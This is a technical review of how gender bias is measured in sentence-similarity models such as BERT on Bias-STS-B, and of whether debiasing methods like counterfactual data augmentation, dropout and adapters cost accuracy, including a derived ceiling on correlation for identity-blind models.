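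Bias-STS-B is a correlation test. An employment correlation of 0.56 could mean that a model has learned a fact about the labour market, or that it applies a stereotype to a sentence that gives no reason for one. Researchers could turn it into a normative test by stating the value behind it, for example that a job title should not make either sex a closer match. A recruiter would probably accept that rule, but someone searching a photo archive for likely pictures of nurses might not.

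### When gender should change the score

"A man is singing" and "A woman is singing" are about different people. They match in the action and differ in who performs it, which fits the description of a 3 on the STS-B scale better than that of a 5. The human ratings of such pairs in STS-B would show how much weight raters give to gender when both sentences state it. Whether an identity swap should change the score depends on what else the sentences contain:

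| Original pair | After the swap | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|
| A man is reading / A mechanic is reading | A woman is reading / A mechanic is reading | No, if only stated meaning counts |
| A man is singing / A man is singing loudly | A woman is singing / A woman is singing loudly | No |
| A man is singing / A man is singing loudly | A woman is singing / A man is singing loudly | Yes, it should fall |
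| A man is on stage / An actress is on stage | A woman is on stage / An actress is on stage | Yes, it should rise |

Bias-STS-B contains only the first kind of pair, so a model that could not tell "man" from "woman" would get a perfect result, a score gap of zero. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures, including this one, would be zero for a model with no concept of gender. Such a model would also rate the singing man and the singing woman as identical. The task correlation would reflect some of these mistakes, because STS-B has pairs that differ in gender, but those pairs are mixed in with all the others.

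Most fairness tests for language models have this weakness. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. They then wrote eight tests, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the groups differ and 1,000 in which they don't. One question is which item a clothing shop that bans headwear may stop a job applicant from wearing, a baseball cap or a hijab. Under US law the answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

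They score each test in two ways. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half for which the model picks the correct group, and $W$ the number in the second half for which it wrongly picks one group over the other. Then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model with $A = 600$ and $W = 200$ has a difference awareness of 0.60 and a contextual awareness of 0.75. A model that treats everyone alike has a difference awareness of zero.

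Wang and colleagues tested ten chat models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling the models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The numbers do not carry over to similarity scores, because they come from factual and ethical questions put to chat models, but the design can be reused in a similarity test. Such a test could include pairs like those in the last two rows of the table, and a debiasing method would have to leave those differences intact.

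### Entailment instead of similarity

Another option is to drop similarity and test whether one sentence follows from the other. Dev and colleagues built a gender test of this kind, much like Bias-STS-B. It pairs "The accountant ate a bagel" with "The man ate a bagel" or "The woman ate a bagel", and uses 164 occupations to make over two million pairs. The correct label is always "neutral", as in their test with nationalities, so each answer is right or wrong by itself. A model that wrongly links accountants to both sexes equally therefore still fails.

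Luo and Glass (2023), in *Logic Against Bias*, propose using entailment to reduce bias as well as to test for it. They trained BERT and two later networks of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They compared these with SimCSE, a method that trains such networks to give related sentences similar embeddings. For each of 65 professions, they checked whether a model linked a sentence such as "The person is a doctor" more closely to male or to female family and social roles. An even split scores 100. They also checked whether the model correctly identified, for example, an aunt as feminine, because they didn't want to reward a model that split evenly only because it failed to recognize gender. The combined score is the product of the two percentages.

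| Model | Recognises gender (%) | Evenness on professions (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, before either kind of training | 64.1 | 91.3 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa with supervised SimCSE | 99.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa entailment, using scores | 99.3 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa entailment, using labels | 88.7 | 95.8 | 85.0 |
| DeBERTa entailment, using labels | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.1 |

The gender check matters because a model that can't recognise gender may still score as even. BERT, in the first row, appears even, but it recognised gender only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. SimCSE recognised gender almost perfectly but was far less even. An evenness of 42.9 corresponds to a split of about 21 to 79. The entailment models scored well on both measures.

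Part of the entailment models' advantage comes from rounding. An entailment model calculates a score for each answer before picking a label, so two different scores can both become "neutral". With BERT, evenness was 68.6 using the scores and 98.4 using the labels. A similarity model would also look fairer if researchers rounded 2.1 and 2.4 to 2. Supervised SimCSE also learns from entailment data but was among the least even models on professions, so such data is not enough by itself.

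The larger problem is that entailment doesn't measure similarity. Luo and Glass plotted the embeddings and found that SimCSE grouped related professions, such as carpenter and plumber, while the entailment model scattered them almost at random. They conclude that entailment models are fairer because they do not preserve similarity. But a search engine needs similarity to rank its results, and if most CVs are "neutral" towards a job description, the labels can't rank them.

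The argument about probability also applies, to some extent, to entailment. Luo and Glass use a loose definition, under which one sentence entails another if the second is likely to be true given the first. If nine in ten nurses are women, "A nurse is walking" arguably entails "A woman is walking" under this definition. The "neutral" label is clearly correct only under a stricter definition.

### Separating stated gender from stereotype

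Dolci and colleagues keep similarity and try to separate the gender that a sentence states from the gender that a model adds. Their bias score ignores openly gendered words such as "she" and counts only the neutral ones. For a sentence $s$, a list of gendered words $L$ and a gender direction $g$, it is

$$\text{bias}(s) = \sum_{w \in s,\; w \notin L} \lvert \cos(w, g) \times I_w \rvert$$

where $I_w$ is the share of the sentence embedding that comes from word $w$. The list has 6,562 entries, most of them first names. Under this definition "My mother is a nurse" is biased because of "nurse", while "mother" is correct information and adds nothing.

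They used the score to find the most stereotyped entries in InferSent's training text. They either removed the worst 3% to 10% or added gender-swapped copies of them, and retrained the model. On a standard test of gender associations, the average effect fell from 1.254 to between 1.012 and 1.209 across the eight retrained versions. None of the eight did worse on STS-B than the original.

The separation works less well for BERT. These are the cosines with the gender direction for each word in "She likes the new pink dress":

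| Word | InferSent | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| She | set to 0 | set to 0 |
| likes | −0.057 | 0.374 |
| the | −0.102 | 0.399 |
| new | −0.001 | 0.371 |
| pink | 0.257 | 0.350 |
| dress | 0.286 | 0.373 |

In InferSent, "pink" and "dress" stand out as female, as the method intends. In Sentence-BERT, every word is about equally female, and "the" is more so than "pink". BERT adjusts each word's numbers to the rest of the sentence, so the numbers for nearby words also reflect the gender of "she", and setting "she" to zero no longer removes it. Most Bias-STS-B experiments use BERT, so this is a serious limitation.

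The word list is also a problem. When Dolci and colleagues scored the sentences in STS-B, the most male-biased was "Capello resigns as England manager", and "Russians rally against Putin's rule" was also in the top ten. Both sentences name particular men, but the list includes only first names, not surnames, so correct information about gender probably counted as stereotype. "A kitten is drinking milk" was among the most female-biased sentences, which is harder to explain.

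### Sensitivity to the templates

Even if equal scores are the right target for neutral professions, the size of a gap may depend on how researchers word the sentences. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of four other bias tests by hand, keeping roughly the same meaning. In a test of sentiment, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the verdict on whether the model favoured men, women or neither. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more with men when the template used "is", 66.5% when it used "was" and 6.1% when it used "can be described as".

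Rewording can also change which model looks best. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made the verbs in Dev and colleagues' gender test negative, so that people "did not buy" things. One model's measured bias fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and it swapped places with another model in the ranking. They also recalculated the results with random samples of the test's 164 occupations. With 10% samples, the ranges for three of the models overlapped so much that their order depended on the sample, and the ranges still overlapped with 25% and 50% samples. Bias-STS-B has only 60 occupations, fewer than the 82 in a 50% sample.

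Testing on a fixed set of sentences can miss a bias entirely. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested a sentiment model and kept only the 34 test cases in which swapping a gendered word changed the output by less than 0.005. They then changed up to three other words in each sentence to make 2.3 million similar sentences, and the model showed a clear bias for most of the word pairs. For "actor" and "actress", they started with two sentences, and the bias changed direction as they added more.

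None of these experiments tested sentence similarity. Bias-STS-B should be more robust than the fill-in-the-blank test, which had one original template, because its sentences describe a wide range of actions. But its sentences all put the person first, as in "A man is walking", so the test can't show whether the gap would persist with a different sentence structure. In Seshadri and colleagues' inference test, changing active sentences to passive ones moved the difference between the sexes from −0.114 to 0.175.

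Sentences from real text about male and female nurses also differ in length, topic and tone, any of which could change a similarity score. Hand-made benchmarks can have problems too. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 study by Blodgett and colleagues that Seshadri and colleagues cite, examined four of them and found unstated assumptions, inconsistencies and a lack of clarity about what they measured. One was StereoSet, which Luo and Glass also used.

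Templates remove those differences, so only the swapped word can cause a gap within an item. Any effect of wording that is the same for "man" and "woman" cancels out. The rewording experiments show that the result may not hold for other sentences, but they don't undermine the comparison within an item. A gap in the templates is therefore good evidence that the model responds to gender where the sentence gives it no reason to, though a gap near zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

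## Does lowering the bias score lower accuracy?

Lowering the bias score usually doesn't lower accuracy by much. When researchers fine-tuned every weight of a debiased BERT model on STS-B, the task correlation ρ changed by about 0.01 or less, apart from one erratic result. But when researchers in a 2024 experiment kept the debiased weights frozen and fine-tuned only briefly, ρ fell from 0.78 to as low as 0.45. There is also some evidence that accuracy falls more on sentences about women than the overall STS-B figure shows.

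Small changes in ρ are hard to interpret because retraining the same model also changes ρ. Across the 100 differently seeded versions of BERT Large in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ρ ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, so a drop of 0.01 in a single run could be chance. More accurate versions had only a weak tendency to be more stereotyped. The rank correlation between ρ and the employment correlation r was 0.21, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.40. But all 100 versions were about equally accurate, so we can't infer from this how r changes when accuracy changes a lot.

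### More dropout, or gender-swapped text

Webster and colleagues debiased BERT Large in two ways. For dropout, they continued pre-training the public model on Wikipedia text for 100,000 steps. They raised the dropout rate to 15% for the attention weights, which control how much each word affects the others, and to 20% for the other internal values. For CDA, they pre-trained a new model from scratch for a million steps on both original and gender-swapped sentences.

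They also debiased ALBERT Large, which has only 18 million weights because all its layers share the same ones. The public version of ALBERT has no dropout, so they added it at a rate of 5%. They then fine-tuned every model on STS-B five times. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the five runs.

| Model | Employment correlation (r) | Task correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, public version | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
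| BERT Large, more dropout | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.15 |
| BERT Large, CDA | 0.06 ± 0.21 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| ALBERT Large, public version | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |
| ALBERT Large, dropout added | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.90 ± 0.00 |
| ALBERT Large, CDA | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.00 |

CDA did not visibly lower BERT's accuracy and lowered ALBERT's by 0.01, and it reduced r far more than dropout did. BERT's average r of 0.06 is well below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that different seeds produced, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it, although single runs varied widely around that average. CDA's main drawback was computing time, since pre-training BERT from scratch took 36 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the extra dropout phase on the same hardware.

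The dropout result for BERT is the least consistent. ρ fell by 0.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Good runs of BERT Large score about 0.89, so at least one run must have scored far lower to produce that spread. For example, four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.54 would give an average of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Webster and colleagues mention that fine-tuning on small datasets can be unstable. If one run failed, dropout usually lowers ρ by much less than 0.07, although a higher risk of failed runs would also be a drawback.

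Webster and colleagues tried rates of 10%, 15% and 20% and reported the combination with the lowest gendered correlations. A gentler setting might have balanced r and ρ better.

### Freezing the debiased layers

In those experiments, fine-tuning could change every layer, so it could also repair damage from the debiasing. To see how much this mattered, Webster and colleagues froze part of BERT Large before fine-tuning it, varying the number of frozen layers from none to 23 of the 24. With 23 frozen, the model had to learn the whole task in its last layer and the output layer.

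All the models stayed accurate when few layers were frozen, though the dropout model's results were again unstable. The dropout model became clearly less accurate than the public model when many layers were frozen, while the CDA model stayed about as accurate as the public model however many were frozen. Webster and colleagues infer that the extra dropout had removed some useful features. Fine-tuning every layer can apparently restore these features, which would explain why the loss of accuracy is hard to see in that case.

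Freezing also affected the bias. Both debiased models had a lower r than the public model however many layers were frozen, and the CDA model had the lowest. In the dropout model, r fell further once more than 16 layers were frozen. Accuracy also fell, but gradually, and Webster and colleagues identify 16 frozen layers as a good compromise.

### An adapter with full fine-tuning

Lauscher and colleagues tested whether an adapter could debias a model as well with far fewer trained weights. They trained an adapter for BERT Base on a CDA version of Wikipedia and a collection of books, using 193 word pairs and about 105 million sentences, and then fine-tuned the whole model on STS-B. For comparison, they fine-tuned the two debiased BERT Large models that Webster and colleagues had released as Zari.

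| Model | Size | Score gap (Δ) | Task correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Base | 0.313 | 0.888 |
| BERT with a debiasing adapter | Base | 0.121 | 0.889 |
| Zari, CDA | Large | 0.087 | 0.894 |
| Zari, dropout | Large | 0.118 | 0.882 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the models have the same size and fine-tuning procedure. The adapter reduced the score gap by 61%, and ρ rose by 0.0015, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Lauscher and colleagues chose the number of training epochs, or passes through the data, on the same development pairs they used to calculate ρ. This makes all the ρ values slightly inflated, but it shouldn't favour one model much over another.

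The Zari models are harder to assess because the table doesn't include an ordinary BERT Large, so part of the difference between 0.313 and 0.087 could come from model size. Size made little difference to r in Webster and colleagues' tests (0.59 for Base and 0.56 for Large), but it could affect the score gap differently.

The dropout version of Zari scored 0.882 here, close to BERT's usual 0.89. This supports the idea that a failed run caused most of the 0.07 drop in the earlier experiment.

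### Fine-tuning can restore bias as well as accuracy

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found a similarly small drop in scores across GLUE, the suite of language tasks that includes STS-B. After fine-tuning, ordinary BERT averaged 77.74, compared with 77.52 for a CDA version and 76.28 for one with more dropout. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed.

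The loss of accuracy may also have been small because the debiasing was weak. On a standard test of gender associations, where zero is ideal, BERT's average effect was 0.620 before debiasing, 0.722 after CDA and 0.765 after dropout, so both methods made it worse. Another method, which repeatedly removes whatever a classifier can use to detect gender, reduced the effect to 0.204 and lowered the GLUE average by about one point. Meade and colleagues ran the association test before fine-tuning and GLUE after it, so their results don't show how much bias remained in the models whose accuracy they measured.

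Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, measured bias after fine-tuning. They applied CDA, dropout and a projection method to seven models related to BERT, and rebuilt Bias-STS-B from its published description because they could not obtain the original. Debiasing lowered the STS bias score in nearly all cases. They then fine-tuned two of the models for 5,500 updates, testing them every 500. Bias increased in both the ordinary and debiased versions, and the benefit of debiasing gradually shrank.

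Most of that training goes beyond normal practice for STS-B. With 16 to 64 pairs per update, 5,500 updates are about 15 to 61 passes through the training data. Kaneko and colleagues considered at most five passes when they chose their main settings. They suggest that debiasing lasts better on STS-B than on two larger tasks partly because STS-B needs little fine-tuning.

Webster and colleagues also saw bias and accuracy rise together during fine-tuning. Accuracy (ρ) and bias (r) both started low. ρ then rose in all the models, while r rose less in the debiased ones or stayed at zero. Training length can therefore produce a false trade-off, because a model whose fine-tuning stops early may look less biased and less accurate even if the debiasing did nothing.

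### A large loss with frozen adapters

In 2024, Jain and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy when they froze their debiasing adapters and trained only a new task adapter on STS-B. They had one debiasing adapter each for gender, race, religion and profession, and MAFIA combines all four through an extra trainable layer. The table compares each adapter's score gap with ordinary BERT's gap on the same attribute.

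| Model | Task correlation (ρ) | Score gap (Δ) | BERT's gap on the same attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 0.78 | | |
| Gender adapter | 0.66 | 0.09 for gender | 0.18 |
| Race adapter | 0.46 | 0.06 for race | 0.09 |
| Religion adapter | 0.45 | 0.06 for religion | 0.07 |
| One adapter for all four attributes | 0.71 | 0.15 for gender | 0.18 |
| Fused model (MAFIA) | 0.84 | 0.12 for gender | 0.18 |

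The gender adapter halved the gender gap but lowered ρ by 0.12. The religion adapter lowered ρ by 0.33 and reduced the religion gap by only 0.01. The fused model had both a higher ρ and a smaller gender gap than ordinary BERT.

Another baseline, labelled "BERT+DA", had a ρ of 0.75 and a gender gap of 0.15. It may be the debiasing adapter in Jain and colleagues' comparisons, which was trained with Lauscher and colleagues' 193 word pairs. The label could also be a misprint for "BERT+AD", Jain and colleagues' name for a model that applies dropout to adapters. If it is the debiasing adapter, those 193 pairs lowered accuracy much less than the 68 gender pairs that Jain and colleagues generated with the help of a language model.

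Jain and colleagues link the low accuracy to a loss of general language ability. They measured this with StereoSet, which includes a test of how often a model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one. The score fell from 84.2 for BERT to 80.2 with the race adapter, 79.4 with the religion adapter and 70.4 with the gender adapter. But the gender adapter had the highest ρ of the three on STS-B despite having the lowest StereoSet score, so something else must have contributed.

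Freezing the debiasing adapter is a more likely cause. In Lauscher and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning could adjust that adapter, whereas here it stayed fixed and the new task adapter had to compensate for it. When Lauscher and colleagues tried freezing it in a test of sentence inference, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. That is a fairly small loss, but their task adapter had 392,702 training examples, while STS-B has only 5,749.

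### Narrower scores

Jain and colleagues looked at the scores that each model gave to 1,000 STS-B pairs. The models with a single debiasing adapter used a much narrower range than ordinary BERT, giving similar scores to almost any pair. This reduces the score gap without making the model treat groups any more alike. Suppose that debiasing only squeezes every score $m$ towards some middle value, so that the new score is

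$$m' = a + c\,m, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

The constant $a$ cancels when we subtract one score from another, so every difference shrinks by the factor $c$. Pearson correlation ignores changes of scale. Therefore

$$\Delta' = c\,\Delta, \qquad \rho' = \rho$$

With $c = 0.5$, the gap halves without lowering ρ, but the model ranks every sentence or CV exactly as before. Jain and colleagues introduced their combined score, useful fairness, partly to penalise the extreme case in which a model gives every pair the same score.

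Narrowing by itself therefore cannot explain why ρ fell. The single-adapter models must also have become worse at distinguishing similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Jain and colleagues illustrate both problems with five handmade examples, in which the models' scores were:

| Sentence pair | BERT | Gender adapter | Race adapter | Fused model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of a flight from New York to Los Angeles | 4.09 | 3.50 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
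| A man flying a plane / a train crash | 1.25 | 3.16 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| A woman flying a plane / a train crash | 1.79 | 3.19 | 1.57 | 1.45 |
| An African American scientist experimenting / scientists experimenting | 3.43 | 3.24 | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| An Asian scientist experimenting / scientists experimenting | 2.99 | 3.27 | 1.75 | 3.61 |

Changing the pilot from a man to a woman raised BERT's score by 0.54. With the gender adapter, the difference was only 0.03, but the model scored the unrelated plane and train sentences above 3 out of 5, almost as high as the two descriptions of the same flight.

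We can allow for the narrower range by dividing the man-woman difference by the distance between the scores for the flight pair and the pair with the male pilot. The result is 19% for BERT (0.54 / 2.84) and 9% for the gender adapter (0.03 / 0.34). The man-woman difference fell by 94% in points, but only by about half relative to each model's range.

The fused model did better on these examples. Its range was the same as BERT's, at 2.84, and its man-woman difference was 0.10, or about 4% of that range. This is weak evidence because it comes from five pairs that the researchers wrote themselves. Dividing each model's Δ by the standard deviation of its STS-B scores would make the same correction on the full test, removing the effect of squeezing all scores evenly into a narrower range.

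### Was the baseline trained for long enough?

The fused model's ρ of 0.84 is weak evidence that debiasing can improve accuracy, because the baseline it beat was low. That baseline scored 0.78 in Jain and colleagues' table, while Webster and colleagues and Lauscher and colleagues both got about 0.89 from ordinary BERT Base. The three papers may have calculated ρ on different STS-B pairs, which could explain part of the difference, though probably not most of it.

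Short training is a likely reason. Jain and colleagues used 512 pairs per update for ten epochs. STS-B has 5,749 training pairs, so their fine-tuning took only 110 to 120 updates. Lauscher and colleagues used 32 pairs per update for two to four epochs, or 360 to 720 updates.

Jain and colleagues also appear to have trained only a task adapter for their baseline, with the rest of BERT frozen. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate Lauscher and colleagues used to train a whole network, although small new modules usually need a higher one. Their RoBERTa baseline reached a ρ of 0.39, which is very low for a model that normally outperforms BERT on this task.

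If the baseline was undertrained, the fused model could have scored higher just because it learned faster. In its standard design, adapter fusion adds three 768 × 768 matrices to each of BERT Base's 12 layers. These hold about 21 million trainable weights, compared with about 0.9 million in a task adapter of the size Jain and colleagues used. With so many more weights to adjust, the fused model can probably fit the task better in 115 updates, regardless of what its adapters have learned.

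Jain and colleagues' own tests of smaller combinations support this. They fused every possible set of two or three debiasing adapters, as well as all four. These are some of the results:

| Fused adapters | Task correlation (ρ) | Gender gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Race and religion | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Religion and profession | 0.83 | 0.39 |
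| Gender and race | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Gender, race and profession | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| All four (MAFIA) | 0.84 | 0.12 |

All 11 combinations beat the baseline, with a ρ between 0.81 and 0.86. The religion and profession adapters each scored 0.45 alone but 0.83 together. But the gender gap was larger than BERT's in six of the 11 combinations. The higher ρ seems to come from fusion itself, since it appeared whether the gender gap grew or shrank.

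The full model reduced the gender gap while fitting the task better than the baseline, even though better fitting tends to bring more bias. But leaving out only the religion adapter, which has no obvious connection with gender, raised the gender gap from 0.12 to 0.32. A jump of this size suggests that the gap varies a lot between training runs, so repeated runs would be needed to confirm the improvement.

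A control experiment could separate the effects of debiasing and better fitting on accuracy. Jain and colleagues could train four adapters on ordinary Wikipedia text with no swapped words, then fuse them in the same way. If that model also scored about 0.84, the swapped text would have added nothing to accuracy.

### Losses on sentences about women

Most STS-B pairs don't depend on gender, so a debiased model could get worse at the pairs that do while its overall ρ hardly changes. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) tested this with BERT Base in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*. They applied each debiasing method during fine-tuning, then compared the debiased model with the original on the 1,500 development pairs and on the subsets that contain female, male or occupational words. The table gives the change in performance on STS-B. On the usual scale, where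 a perfect correlation is 100, −1 means the correlation fell by 0.01.

| Debiasing method | All 1,500 pairs | Female words (513 pairs) | Male words (1,277 pairs) | Occupations (151 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.10 |
| Dropout | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Projection | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.34 |

CDA lowered accuracy almost twice as much on pairs with female words as on all pairs. Kaneko and colleagues point out that CDA swaps words without regard to context, so it can turn "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant". Training on such sentences may remove correct knowledge about gender along with the stereotypes.

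A difference of one or two points could come from the random seed, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. Still, Kaneko and colleagues tested three methods on nine tasks, and in all 27 cases the debiased model's score relative to the original's was worse on the examples with female words than on the whole set. These cases aren't independent, since they share the same original model and word lists, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

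The group with male words seems too large. It contains 85% of the STS-B development pairs and all 71 examples of another task. In their 2022 paper, the same researchers counted only 2,126 masculine words in the STS-B data. If that count covers the 5,749 training pairs, at most 37% of them could contain one. The two papers used different word lists, but the gap more likely arose because the search also matched parts of words, such as the "he" in "the". The female group may have a similar problem, because "her" appears in "there" and "other". If so, it includes many pairs that aren't about women, and the true loss on sentences about women could be larger than 1.95 points.

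These results are less favourable to CDA than Webster and colleagues' were, possibly because of when the swapped text was used. Webster and colleagues used it in pre-training and then fine-tuned on the ordinary STS-B pairs, which gave the model a chance to relearn what it needed for the task. Kaneko and colleagues did not measure how much bias each method removed, so it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy was worthwhile.

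### More natural swapped sentences

If clumsy swaps cause the loss, better sentences should reduce it. Parihar and colleagues tested this in 2026 with context-aware CDA, in which a larger language model rewrites the swapped sentences. The method also discards the 30% of rewritten sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty is highest. After fine-tuning on STS-B, BERT had a lower bias score with context-aware CDA than with plain CDA. For GPT-2, a model that predicts text from left to right, the two methods did about equally well.

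They did not report ρ for these models, so the STS-B results show their bias but not their accuracy. On StereoSet's test of language ability, BERT scored 79.87 before debiasing, 68.41 after plain CDA and 78.67 after context-aware CDA. The context-aware version therefore avoided about 90% of the drop seen with plain CDA.

The damage from plain CDA was unusually large. Meade and colleagues found a loss of only 1.09 points on the same test after 2,000 steps of CDA. Parihar and colleagues trained for much longer, and found that the bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 epochs. They also used news commentary instead of Wikipedia. Long training on a narrow set of altered sentences could plausibly harm a model's general language ability. It is less clear that this would lower ρ, because Jain and colleagues' gender adapter lost more language ability than their race adapter but still had a much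 higher ρ.

### When a cost appears

Debiasing lowers accuracy most clearly when fine-tuning has little chance to compensate for it. Webster and colleagues' dropout model lost accuracy when most of its layers were frozen, and Jain and colleagues' single adapters lost far more with both freezing and very short training. With normal fine-tuning of all the weights, any overall loss of accuracy on STS-B is too small to distinguish from the effect of the random seed, and the bias score can still fall by more than half. CDA may lower accuracy more on sentences about women, especially when researchers apply it during fine-tuning.

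This finding covers only a few methods and models, so it does not show whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in principle. It also depends on comparing papers that changed several things at once. A single experiment could separate the effects of these changes by training adapters on either ordinary or swapped text, freezing them or not, and fine-tuning for either 115 or 700 updates. Running each of the eight combinations with five seeds would take 40 runs, each lasting minutes with BERT Base on STS-B. For every run, researchers would need to report ρ for all pairs and for the pairs that mention women, along with Δ and the standard deviation of the scores.

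## Must a fairer model be less accurate?

It depends on what the model has to ignore. Gender sometimes changes how people rate a pair of sentences, so a model that ignores gender everywhere can't match every rating. But a perfect result on Bias-STS-B requires equal scores only where one of the two sentences leaves gender unstated, and this need reduce accuracy little or not at all. Much of the accuracy lost in experiments is probably due to the debiasing methods, which can remove or overwrite other information along with gender.

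### The ceiling for an identity-blind model

Let $y$ be the human rating of a sentence pair and $z$ the same pair with identity removed. People would rate "A man is singing" and "A man is singing" as more similar than "A man is singing" and "A woman is singing", but both pairs have the same $z$, in which each sentence is "A person is singing". An identity-blind model's score $f(z)$ depends only on $z$, so it must be the same for both pairs.

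The part of $y$ that such a model can predict is the average rating for each $z$, written $\mathbb{E}[y \mid z]$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(z),\, y)}{\sigma_f\, \sigma_y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(z),\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid z])}{\sigma_f\, \sigma_y} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid z])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

The total variance of the ratings is the variance between different values of $z$ plus the average variance within them. The ceiling is therefore

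$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid z)]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

Suppose that in 10% of pairs a swap changes the rating by 2 points, for example from 5 to 3, and that both versions are equally common. The two versions' ratings each lie 1 point from their average, so their variance is 1. In the other 90% a swap changes nothing and the variance is 0, so the average variance within $z$ is 0.1. If all the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, their variance is 2.25 and the ceiling is √(1 − 0.1/2.25) ≈ 0.98.

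These figures are illustrative. If one version were nine times as common as the other, the ceiling would be 0.99. Researchers would need human ratings of both versions for a sample of STS-B pairs to estimate the real ceiling.

A model with a ρ of 0.89 can still lose accuracy by becoming identity-blind, even though the ceiling is 0.98. It accounts for 0.89², or about 79%, of the variance in the ratings. If its scores are the best predictions it can make and already reflect the 2-point differences, ignoring identity lowers that share by 0.1/2.25, or about 4 percentage points, and ρ falls to about 0.865. That is a bigger drop than most experiments found after fine-tuning all the weights, so either the invented figures overstate the drop or the debiased models still use gender where it matters.

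Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove a matching result for squared error. If $A$ is the identity and $U$ is everything else about the example, the smallest possible increase in error is

$$\sigma_A^2 \; \mathbb{E}_U\!\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=a] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1-a]\right)^2\right]$$

With two equally common versions, $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.25. The example above gives 0.25 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.1, the same as the variance within $z$. The proof assumes that identity is independent of everything else, which is doubtful for STS-B because sentences about men and women may describe different things. The ceiling on ρ holds without that assumption.

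### What Bias-STS-B requires

The ceiling of 0.98 applies to a model that ignores gender in every pair. Narrower requirements cost less:

| Which swaps must leave the score unchanged? | Example | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Any swap | man singing / man singing → woman singing / man singing | 0.98 with the invented figures |
| Swaps in both sentences at once | man singing / man singing → woman singing / woman singing | 1, if people rate both versions equally |
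| Swaps where the other sentence states no gender | man reading / mechanic reading → woman reading / mechanic reading | 1, if people rate both versions equally |

Bias-STS-B tests only the last kind. Even if people do rate the two versions differently, a fairer model would lose very little accuracy. Kaneko and colleagues found occupation words in only 151 of the 1,500 development pairs. Suppose all 151 were like the mechanic pair, and people's ratings of the two versions differed by 0.2 points. The variance within those pairs would be 0.01, and the ceiling would be 0.9998.

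Zhou and colleagues also show that the fair predictor with the lowest possible error scores both versions with the best unrestricted model and returns the average, weighted by how common each group is. A similarity model would score the mechanic sentence against both the "man" sentence and the "woman" sentence, and use the average for both pairs. This would make the score gap Δ on Bias-STS-B exactly zero for any model, but the model would have to run twice per pair. The averaging should apply only where one sentence leaves gender unstated. Otherwise the two singing pairs, rated 5 and 3, would both get a 4.

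This works well on templates because the swapped version is easy to write. In a CV, other wording may still hint at the person's gender after the swap. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average remaining difference is at most $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in constructing the swapped version and $L$ limits how fast the model's output changes with its input.

### Theorems that prove a trade-off

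Some well-known results prove a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, but for a different kind of fairness. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) studies yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other should get a yes. A classifier that assigns yes to a share $p$ of each group must be wrong for at least $|0.6 - p|$ of the first and $|0.4 - p|$ of the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.2, the difference between the groups' true rates. If the true rates are equal, the bound is zero.

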